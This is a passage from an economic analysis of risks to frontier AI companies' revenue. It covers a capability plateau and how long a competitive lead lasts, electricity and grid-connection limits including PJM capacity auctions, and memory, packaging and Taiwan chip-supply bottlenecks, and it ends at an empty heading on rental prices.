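Demand could keep growing for years after the models stopped improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption trails invention by decades in safety-critical fields.

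Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they write about society rather than company revenue. But if they are right about adoption, customers have found only a small part of the work that today's models can do. PwC, a large accounting and consulting firm, reportedly used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. Other insurers could do the same with the models they already have, once they reorganised the work.

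AI spending also seems to have room to grow. If the median firm on Ramp spent six times as much on AI as it does now, it would still spend only about 1% as much per employee as the heaviest users.

Slow adoption helps the frontier companies less than it helps AI in general. A firm that starts using AI in 2029 may need only a cheap open-weight model. The frontier companies would then earn nothing from that firm unless they matched the price or sold it something besides the model.

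### How long would the lead last?

Optimists and pessimists about a plateau disagree mainly about how quickly trailing companies would catch up with the leaders. Optimists treat a trained model as equipment that loses its value quickly, often in less than six months, because a better model replaces it. If progress slowed, each model would stay competitive for longer, giving its developer more time to recover the training cost. The next model might also cost less, since companies would increase their training budgets more slowly.

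Pessimists reply that a model keeps its value only until someone else sells an equally good one. If Chinese developers can catch up in half a year and publish their models' weights, hosting companies will soon sell the same abilities at close to the cost of inference. Whatever stopped the leaders would stop the followers too, as optimists point out, but only after the followers had caught up and the leaders had lost their advantage.

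The optimists' case is stronger if progress becomes very expensive rather than impossible. Richer companies could then get further before stopping, and poorer followers might stall some way behind them.

A hypothetical company shows how much the length of the lead matters. Each year it has revenue of $60 billion and spends $15 billion on serving customers, $30 billion on research and training, and $10 billion on everything else. Its annual profit is therefore $5 billion. Its gross margin is 75%, which is within the range of estimates for Anthropic. When progress stops, the company needs a year to be sure that it has stopped, and then cuts research to $5 billion a year.

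Once followers catch up, the company cuts its prices by 60% to compete. Its gross margin falls to 37.5%, near the top of the range estimated for Chinese developers. The table below assumes that customers buy the same volume throughout.

| | Followers catch up in six months | Followers catch up in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year 1 | $42bn | $60bn |
| Revenue, year 2 | $24bn | $60bn |
| Revenue, year 3 | $24bn | $60bn |
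| Profit, year 1 | −$13bn | $5bn |
| Profit, year 2 | −$6bn | $30bn |
| Profit, year 3 | −$6bn | $30bn |
| Total profit | −$25bn | $65bn |

With a three-year lead, the company profits greatly from the plateau. It earns $65 billion before its revenue also drops to $24 billion in year four. With a six-month lead, prices fall before the company's costs do, and it loses money every year.

More customers could make the company with the short lead profitable. At the lower price, it breaks even if volume rises by two thirds. If volume rises to 2.5 times its old level, revenue returns to $60 billion and profit is $7.5 billion, more than before the plateau.

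Long computing contracts make this growth more important. If the company can't cancel $17 billion of computing rent in its old research budget, its loss in year two rises from $6 billion to $23 billion. But if volume grows 2.5-fold, it needs more machines to serve customers and can use the ones it ordered for training.

The current lead of closed models is closer to six months than to three years. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three to six months on most measures, though stronger unreleased models could give the leaders several extra months. For the lead to last three years, Chinese developers would probably have to stop publishing weights, or run short of money or chips. A single company would also have to stay ahead of other companies with closed models, which now often catch up within weeks.

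### Which companies would lose what?

A general plateau would very probably cut gross margins, but revenue looks more likely to stall than to collapse. If prices fell by 60% over two years, the frontier companies' volume would have to grow by 25% to keep revenue at half its old level. If cheaper serving let prices fall by 80%, volume would have to grow 2.5-fold. Volume has recently grown much faster than that, but some of the growth came from better models taking on longer tasks, and a plateau would end that source of growth. Some new work would also go to companies that host open-weight models. The chance that a plateau would lead to a collapse is perhaps one in six.

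Anthropic's revenue would be the most exposed to a halt in progress, because most of it comes from metered sales at premium prices. The company has long computing contracts, so ending training would save it little before 2030 unless new customers could use the machines.

OpenAI's subscriptions and advertising would probably hold up better than metered sales, since people who use ChatGPT out of habit may not care which model is best. Its problem would be raising money, because investors could refuse to fund the next two years of losses long before subscribers left. Google could withstand low prices the longest because it has its own chips and profits from other businesses.

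All three would have more reason to sell applications, where customers pay for more than the model. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, who argues that if selling models earns only commodity margins, developers will need revenue from applications to justify their spending on data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI already have strong programming agents. But selling more applications would also put them in greater competition with the companies that buy their models, as Anthropic found with Spellbook.

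## Could a lack of electricity stop the industry's growth?

Even with better models and eager customers, AI companies' sales could stop growing if their new machines had no electricity.

Forecasts and news reports often mix up power and energy. Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over time, measured in watt-hours. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) uses one gigawatt-hour of energy every hour, or 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year if it never stops.

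A grid can have spare capacity for most of the year but none when demand peaks. Suppose a region's power stations can deliver 20 gigawatts, and its customers use 12 gigawatts on average but 20 on the hottest afternoon of the year. The region could supply a new one-gigawatt data centre almost all year, but not on that afternoon.

### From application to first electricity

A developer first applies to the local utility or grid operator, whose engineers study whether the existing lines and power stations can handle the extra load. A large site often needs a new high-voltage line, and sometimes a new power station. It also needs large transformers, which lower the line's voltage to a level the site can use.

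| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Application and studies | Several months to more than a year |
| New transmission line | 4 to 8 years |
| Large transformer, from order to delivery | Up to 4 years |
| New gas power station, including the wait for a turbine | 5 years or more |
| The data centre itself | 2 to 3 years |

The times for lines, transformers and data centres come from 2025 reports by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The other two are rough estimates. Many steps overlap, but a data centre can't open until the slowest one is finished. If a building takes two and a half years and its power line, started at the same time, takes five, the building stands idle for two and a half years.

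In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy told developers of large sites in Northern Virginia, which has the world's biggest cluster of data centres, that they might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in storage that it couldn't plug in.

More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Many will never be built, because developers often apply in several places and build in only one.

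Grid operators are trying to weed out the weaker applications. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes rules that make developers show their projects are well advanced, commit money to keep their place in the queue, or compete for scarce capacity. Texas has started studying applications in batches, but BloombergNEF found no evidence so far that this helps.

### Demand in 2030

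The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption at data centres built for AI rose by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its November 2026 outlook, the agency forecasts that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Their average power demand would then rise by 59 gigawatts in five years, from 55 to 114.

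The IEA's forecast is for what the industry will manage to build, which is less than it would like. According to the agency's earlier 2026 report, which projected 950 terawatt-hours, bottlenecks have made faster growth before 2030 less likely, even though investment is booming. The report expects consumption at AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year.

The planned projects would need far more power than some grids can supply. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the November outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Running at full power for a year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News reports that in some of the main markets, the planned projects would together use more power than current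 peak demand.

Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can now support. In late 2025, large users had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, where record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Texas could not build all of that by 2030, and the IEA does not expect it to.

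### The strain on America's largest electricity market

PJM runs the grid for 66 million people in the eastern United States, including Northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available in a future year, and customers pay for this capacity on top of the energy they use. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333.44 for the year starting in June 2027. That was the highest price the rules allowed, and PJM still bought 6.6 gigawatts less than it wanted.

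The next auction, in July 2026, also hit the price cap, and the shortfall grew (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). The shortfall means PJM will have a smaller reserve if power stations fail during a heatwave or a winter storm, though blackouts aren't certain.

In August, PJM asked federal regulators to approve an extra "backstop" auction to bring in new supply. It expects data-centre demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). PJM is also preparing rules for cutting power to data centres when supply runs short (Patel, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, 2026).

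### What a gigawatt costs and what it earns

A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents each, its electricity costs about $700 million.

The revenue from the same gigawatt is much larger. In January 2026, OpenAI's Sarah Friar reported that the company had ended 2025 with about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity and more than $20 billion of annualized revenue, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. Dividing its actual 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion by its average capacity that year, about 1.25 gigawatts, gives nearly the same figure.

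Anthropic probably earns more per gigawatt today. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing. OpenAI's contract with the cloud company Oracle, reportedly $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, implies a rent of about $13 billion per gigawatt a year. If Anthropic pays $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, it earns roughly $17 billion to $23 billion in revenue on each gigawatt.

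| Electricity price | Yearly bill for one gigawatt | Share of $10bn revenue | Share of $20bn revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.7bn | 7% | 3.5% |
| 16 cents | $1.4bn | 14% | 7% |
| 24 cents | $2.1bn | 21% | 10.5% |

Expensive electricity therefore raises a frontier AI company's costs but doesn't threaten its survival. PJM's record capacity price adds about $120 million a year to the cost of a gigawatt of power, or 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fuel crisis would be manageable too. Natural gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for large American data centres by 2030, and Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has made energy markets deeply uncertain. If higher gas prices added 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt would cost another $350 million a year.

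A lack of power is much more serious. A company with customers waiting but no electricity for its next gigawatt of computing capacity could forgo $10 billion to $20 billion of sales a year. It would lose less profit than that, because it would also avoid paying for the machines, and the next gigawatt may earn less than the average one. But even a tenth of that revenue would cover the whole electricity bill at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so companies have good reason to pay two or three times the normal price to get power sooner.

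### Building a power station next door

Developers who can't wait for the grid can generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that work has begun at only about a fifth of the American projects, and at most of those it may be only land clearing.

A site without a grid connection needs spare generators in case one breaks down. The load from its AI servers can also repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers must therefore build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. If the agency's figure of 15 to 27 gigawatts counts the full capacity of the plants, they would reliably serve only about 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand. That is still 15% to 35% of the worldwide increase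 the agency expects by 2030.

The extra equipment is affordable. If generating capacity costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, the spare 0.3 to 0.7 gigawatts would cost between $0.75 billion and $1.75 billion, which is about one to two months of revenue at $10 billion a year. Getting the equipment is harder, since orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA also doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for large projects.

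Solar panels are quicker to buy, but a site running on them alone needs a lot of land. In a sunny place, panels produce about a fifth of their maximum output on average, so one gigawatt of steady demand takes about five gigawatts of panels, covering roughly 120 square kilometres, plus batteries for the night. BloombergNEF reports that renewables supply very little on-site power because they need more land than gas and are harder to turn on when required.

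Many developers plan to use their gas plants only until they get a grid connection. But once the plants are built, it may be cheaper to keep running them. BloombergNEF estimates that if developers built every gas plant they have announced for American data centres, the plants would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. That could strengthen local opposition to later projects.

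### Using less at the busiest hours

A data centre could also agree to use less power at the few moments when the grid is full. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University tested this idea using several years of hourly demand data from 22 American grid areas, which together cover about 95% of the country's peak load. They calculated how much constant new demand each area could add if the new users cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the area's existing peak.

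| Share of its yearly energy the new demand gives up | New demand the grids could add | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 2.5 hours |

Even the smallest figure, 76 gigawatts, is larger than the worldwide increase the IEA expects by 2030. If a data centre lost 1% of its sales by giving up 1% of its energy, the loss would be about $100 million a year per gigawatt, far less than the cost of waiting several years.

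The data centre may not have to lose any work. It could pause a training run, move requests to another region or use batteries. A one-gigawatt site would need 750 megawatt-hours of storage to cut its grid demand by a quarter for three hours. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $150 million, which is less than a week's revenue. Data centre operators already want batteries to smooth out swings in their load, and the IEA expects 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

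The Duke study measures how much power the grids could generate, not whether the local lines could carry it. A site in Northern Virginia can't use a spare power station in Ohio if the line between them is full. The cuts would also cluster during heatwaves and cold spells, when every data centre operator in the region would be trying to move work elsewhere.

Grid operators have started to offer such arrangements, known as non-firm connections, which let customers connect sooner if they accept occasional cuts in supply. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could connect up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts now waiting worldwide. This may be the most promising way around the limit, because it needs fewer new lines, turbines and transformers.

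### Building in other countries

A data centre does not have to be near its customers. A signal crosses the Atlantic and returns in less than a tenth of a second, a delay that hardly matters to someone whose AI agent works for an hour. Some customers can't send their data abroad, but an AI company could train its models overseas and serve those customers from its American data centres.

Nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power was in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so other countries have had to supply much less electricity for AI. BloombergNEF examines Brazil, India, Indonesia and Malaysia as newer markets. Some of them may have spare power, but a few one-gigawatt sites could use it up.

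China has the most spare electricity. Fortune (2025) reports that the technology analyst Rui Ma, who toured the country's AI centres in 2025, found that people there took electricity for granted. American companies can't easily use that power because of political restrictions and limits on chip exports. It instead helps Chinese developers, which could keep selling tokens cheaply if a power shortage pushed up American prices.

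Foreign sites also carry risks. The IEA notes that data centres in conflict zones have already been attacked. The Gulf states have gas, money and ambitious plans for AI, but fighting in the region makes them less attractive than they were in 2025 to companies facing queues for power in America.

### Is American power a smaller obstacle than people think?

Goldman Sachs has warned that the weak American grid could hold back the AI industry's growth. Epoch AI disagreed in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), arguing that electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI data centre, so developers can pay far more for power than other users and still build. They can use gas generators, solar panels with batteries, or flexible grid connections. The United States added little generating capacity for years because demand hardly grew, so that record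 doesn't prove it can't add more now.

The figures above support this argument. If power makes up a tenth of the cost of computing and its price doubles, the total cost rises by only 10%. The large technology companies also have plenty to spend, with about $670 billion going into AI computing clusters in 2026 by Carnegie's estimate.

But paying more doesn't always produce equipment sooner. One developer can outbid another for a turbine, but if factories can make only a hundred this year, the industry will get only a hundred, however much developers pay. PJM's auctions seem to support this, since prices rose more than elevenfold and the shortfall still grew. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy told Howland that the system fails to bring in new power stations or get customers to cut their use at peak times.

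PJM is a poor test of Epoch AI's claim, though. Its price cap stops data centres from offering what the power is worth to them, and its auctions have been held too close to the delivery year for anyone to build a large power station in response. What developers spend on generating their own electricity shows how much they will pay outside the auction. Factories can also expand if orders stay high for a few years.

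Epoch AI is probably right about 2030 but less likely to be right about the next two years. Over five years, companies can pay for new factories and power stations to be built. But a company that needs another gigawatt in 2027 has to find capacity that someone ordered in 2024, or a grid operator willing to connect it on flexible terms.

### Local opposition and household bills

Money is also less effective at overcoming opposition from neighbours who don't want a data centre. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns, found that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025, up from $64 billion in the previous eleven months. Opponents had stopped only $18 billion of that earlier total outright. Heatmap, an energy news site, found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects after local opposition in 2025, four times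 as many as in 2024. Those projects would have used 4.7 gigawatts.

Residents object to noise, water use, gas turbines and the loss of farmland. Some counties and towns have temporarily banned all new data centres, and lawsuits challenge some of these bans as unconstitutional. A developer who is blocked in one county can often build in another, so most of the 4.7 gigawatts are probably delayed rather than lost. At $10 billion per gigawatt, a one-year delay would still postpone up to $47 billion of sales.

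Opposition could spread because AI itself is unpopular. The talk *14 Ways of Looking at AI* cites polls in which 70% to 90% of Americans are sceptical of AI and want heavy regulation. It argues that it will be hard to persuade people to pay for a bigger grid, or to live near a nuclear plant, for a technology whose makers tell them it will take their jobs.

The sharpest dispute is now over electricity bills. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the costs in the July 2026 capacity auction to data centres (Howland, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). That averages about $95 for each of the 66 million people in PJM's region, although businesses pay part of it. Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion total cost of the last four auctions.

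Some of this money pays for data centres that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand. In November, the monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

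In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), SemiAnalysis argues instead that PJM's auction design is the main reason bills have risen by about 20%. Its analysts rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that errors in the model will cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both sides could be partly right, since a badly designed auction makes any increase in demand more expensive.

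Data centres can lower electricity bills where the grid has spare capacity. If a network costs $1 billion a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the network cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours without needing new lines reduces that to 8.3 cents. Around Northern Virginia, new demand usually does need new lines, so the effect on bills depends on whether regulators make the data centres pay for them.

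Paying more of these costs would be a cheap way for AI companies to reduce opposition. A developer that gave $100 million a year to the neighbours of a one-gigawatt site would spend 1% of the revenue in the lower of the two cases above. Moratoria are a greater danger than higher charges because a developer can't avoid them by paying more.

### How would a power shortage affect revenue?

When there isn't enough power to serve everyone, companies can raise prices. Suppose a company can serve a billion tasks a month at 50 cents each, but customers want 1.3 billion. If the elasticity of demand is 1, it can raise the price to 65 cents and still sell everything it can produce. It then earns $650 million a month, as much as it would earn by serving all 1.3 billion tasks at the old price. The shortage reduces its revenue if demand is more elastic than that, and increases it if demand is less elastic.

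If prices rose, some customers would switch to a seller with spare machines, perhaps one using an open-weight model, which would limit how far prices could rise. The frontier companies also wouldn't keep all the gain, because the owners of data centres that already have power could charge them more rent, as happened to Anthropic in the third quarter.

Companies can also do more with the electricity they have. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Customers offset some of this saving as they keep moving to agents and other uses that can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple question. But agents also bring in far more revenue per request.

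Finally, the companies could use their research machines to serve customers. Serving customers took about a quarter of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, so in principle it could have handled nearly four times as much customer work without new machines. No company would do this for long, because it would fall behind in research, but the switch could get a company through a year of delayed power connections.

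These options make it unlikely that a lack of electricity alone will stall revenue. If electricity use at AI data centres grows by 25% a year, as the IEA expects, and the frontier companies keep their share of it, their revenue will stall only if they earn about a fifth less per unit of electricity each year. Competition could cause such a fall, but a power shortage would push prices up. Even if shortages cut the growth in electricity use to 10% a year, revenue could still grow by 10% a year with no rise in prices. The chance that a lack of electricity by itself causes a stall before the end of 2028 is perhaps one in twenty.

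Power delays are much more likely to slow growth than to stop it, but share prices could drop even while revenue was still rising. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic's by 41%. With 25% more electricity each year, OpenAI would have to earn about 20% more per unit of electricity every year, and Anthropic 13% more. Rising efficiency or a larger share of the industry's electricity could make up the difference, but falling token prices would make this harder.

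An electricity shortage is far less likely to cause a collapse than a stall, and the chance of a collapse is well below 1%. New data centres may wait years for a connection, but existing ones are already connected and could keep serving their customers. A shortage would halve revenue only if it shut down more than half of the companies' present capacity and they couldn't raise prices. The cuts in the Duke study would take away at most 1% of the new data centres' energy. A war or a long grid failure could do much more damage, but probably not to most American data centres for a whole year.

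## Could a shortage or a surplus of chips cut revenue?

A data centre with a grid connection earns nothing until it has chips, and chips are in short supply in late 2026. But the industry is ordering so many for later years that it could end up with a surplus.

### What goes into an AI chip

In an AI chip, a logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's parameters and deliver them to the die very quickly. Each stack consists of layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A step called advanced packaging joins the die and the stacks on a thin sheet of silicon wiring.

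The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic dies and controls nearly all of this packaging, which it calls CoWoS, according to Epoch AI. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but they had few other buyers to outbid for packaging or HBM.

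Packaging has since become easier to get. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites an estimate that the CoWoS shortfall would shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. TSMC plans to double its capacity by 2028 (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026). New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, 2026).

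Memory is now the tightest bottleneck. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to open, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. In October, SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Some customers are switching from 12-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones so that the same amount of memory is enough for more chips.

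SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks the worst will be over by mid-2027 but doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both companies sell memory, so they benefit if customers order early. But SK hynix's customers have signed five-year contracts backed by deposits, so they seem to believe the forecasts too.

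### What expensive memory adds to the cost of a token

Global DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier. The price of a stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may rise from $600 to $1,300 in 2027, according to *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026).

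To write each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so the speed of the memory usually limits how many tokens it can produce. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, therefore measures the cost of serving in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) read:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\dfrac{1.5\,P}{4 \times 8760} + 0.08 \times 1.3\,W + 0.25}{3.6\,B\,\eta}$$

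The numerator is the cost of one chip for one hour. *P* is the chip's price, and the factor of 1.5 adds the cost of the rest of the system. The owner spreads that sum over four years of 8,760 hours each. *W* is the chip's power in kilowatts. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 30% for cooling and other losses. The last 25 cents pay for staff and maintenance. The denominator is the number of petabytes the chip reads in that hour. *B* is its memory speed in terabytes per second, and *η* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice.

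Nvidia's GB300 chip costs $55,000, uses 1.4 kilowatts and can read up to 8 terabytes per second. At 55% efficiency, it reads about 16 petabytes an hour. Each hour costs $2.75, or 17.4 cents per petabyte. In Matsuoka's base case, memory prices return to normal from 2028, but in the shortage case they stay high until 2030.

| Cost per petabyte | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip, base case | 17.4 cents | 10.2 cents | 7.2 cents |
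| New chip, shortage case | 17.4 cents | 10.7 cents | 9.3 cents |
| Older chip, already paid off | 5.4 cents | 5.4 cents | 2.2 cents |

Even in the shortage case, the cost of serving nearly halves by 2029 because newer chips read memory much faster. But serving is still 29% more expensive that year than it would be without the shortage. If serving costs 15% to 48% of revenue, the range estimated for Anthropic, that difference would reduce gross margin by 4 to 14 percentage points.

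Buyers have so far accepted higher prices. Some server makers raised prices by up to 45% months after customers signed contracts, and financial firms still paid (Ferreira, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, 2026). Microsoft expected higher component prices to account for about $25 billion of its $190 billion capital spending in the 2026 financial year (Epoch AI, *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, 2026).

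### A luxury tier and a mass market

Matsuoka expects expensive memory to split the AI market in two. In his model, the computation used in a leading training run grows 2.5-fold a year, while the cost per operation falls by 25% a year in the base case and 10% in the shortage case. The cost of a run therefore rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to about $18 billion in 2030 in the base case, or about $38 billion in the shortage case. Over the same period, the cost of matching the previous generation by building on an open-weight model falls from $40 million to about $5 million.

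Most customers would then use cheap open-weight models on older chips. The frontier companies would have to recover their training costs from the minority who need the best model. If they have financed their data centres on the assumption that everyone would pay for the best model, they won't earn enough to cover the cost of those data centres.

The $1.5 billion starting point looks high, at least for Anthropic. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If an H100, an older Nvidia chip, performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2.74 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $190 million. If costs grew from there at Matsuoka's rates, a run would cost only $2.3 billion to $4.9 billion in 2030. These estimates leave out experiments and failed runs, which can cost more than the final run.

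Evidence for the split is mixed. In late May 2026, Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter from 11% of the tokens, so many customers were paying luxury prices. However, Matsuoka treats a cut of more than 30% in the price of a leading closed model as a sign that cheap models are pulling down prices in the top tier, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's output by a third six weeks after his paper came out. The top tier has lasted so far, partly because the companies keep adding better models above the ones they discount.

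### Would fewer chips mean slower progress?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how a slowdown in computation would affect time horizons. In their model, a horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the quality of the training methods, and methods improve only as fast as companies can run experiments, which also takes computation. Horizons and computation both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies

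$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past computation growth}} \times \text{future computation growth}$$

If computation has been quadrupling each year while horizons grew 3.3-fold, a slowdown to doubling each year would halve computation's exponential growth rate. Horizons would then grow only 1.8-fold a year (the square root of 3.3).

One part of the model was checked on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same methods but differ in size. Ten times the training computation made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The trend was fairly straight, though the gains shrank slightly for the largest models.

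Under OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend predicts. If the shrinking gains are real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

Newer measurements suggest that these dates are too late. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027. Even if growth halved immediately, they would reach it in mid-2028, earlier than in the forecast that assumes no slowdown.

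These measurements weaken the assumption that only computation limits research, but they don't test what happens when computation slows, because it hasn't slowed yet. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research work, which the main version of the model leaves out. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computation rules out the strongest versions of that assumption, but that a shortage could still slow research later.

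The forecast may also be too optimistic because it assumes that the amount of computation a dollar buys will keep growing as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. Higher memory prices make that less likely.

A slowdown caused by scarce chips threatens revenue less than an architectural plateau does. The companies with the fewest chips also slow down, so the leaders may keep their advantage.

### If Taiwan's chips stopped coming

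A blockade of Taiwan or a war there could cut off almost all new AI chips. TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, but AsiaAI.FYI notes that some wafers made there may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Building enough packaging capacity elsewhere would probably take more than a year.

Even if a tenth of the chips already in data centres failed each year, about four fifths would still be running after two years, and companies could charge customers more to use them. The bigger danger to revenue is the recession that a war would probably cause, because many customers would cut their budgets.

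The chance that conflict stops most of Taiwan's chip exports before the end of 2028 is perhaps 4%. If that happened, revenue would be more likely than not to stall, and it might have a 20% chance of collapsing, which would put the overall chance of a collapse from this cause below 1%. These are rough judgements, because there is no good precedent.

Export controls are more likely but less damaging. In June 2026, days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted the model, then lifted the restriction on June 30. Matsuoka gives a 12% chance to a scenario in which such controls divide the world market by 2030. The frontier companies would lose foreign customers, but they could charge more at home if Western governments also restricted Chinese open-weight models.

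### How a surplus could build up

Chip buyers commit years ahead, so machines can keep arriving after demand has weakened. Matsuoka expects installed capacity to grow about 2.6-fold between 2026 and 2029. He also assumes that each token needs 30% less memory traffic every year, as models and software become more efficient. If token use grows by a factor *g* each year, the share of capacity in use in 2029 is

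$$\frac{(0.7\,g)^3}{2.6}$$

If token use doubles every year, the machines run at full capacity, but if it grows 1.5-fold a year, fewer than half are busy. Slower efficiency gains would help the machines' owners, because with gains of 15% a year instead of 30%, token use would need to grow only about 1.6-fold a year to keep most of the machines busy.

Volume on Vercel's gateway has recently grown much faster than that, but Matsuoka argues that published figures exaggerate demand because they include unrequested AI summaries in Google searches, tokens sold below cost in China, and agents rereading the same text. He thinks growth in tokens without growth in dollars would be the clearest sign of a coming crash. Ramp's customers showed this pattern in October, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly, and he would want to see the pattern last for two quarters.

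He estimates a 25% chance of a crash by 2030. This is his own judgement, and it ranged from 15% to 30% over five revisions of the paper.

Memory makers say they are guarding against a surplus. SK hynix will build the shells of new factories early but install equipment only as demand appears. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), the company also argues that more factories won't necessarily produce much more memory, because advanced products take more resources to make. But the industry has misjudged demand before. In early 2023 it had 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*.

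### What rental prices show now

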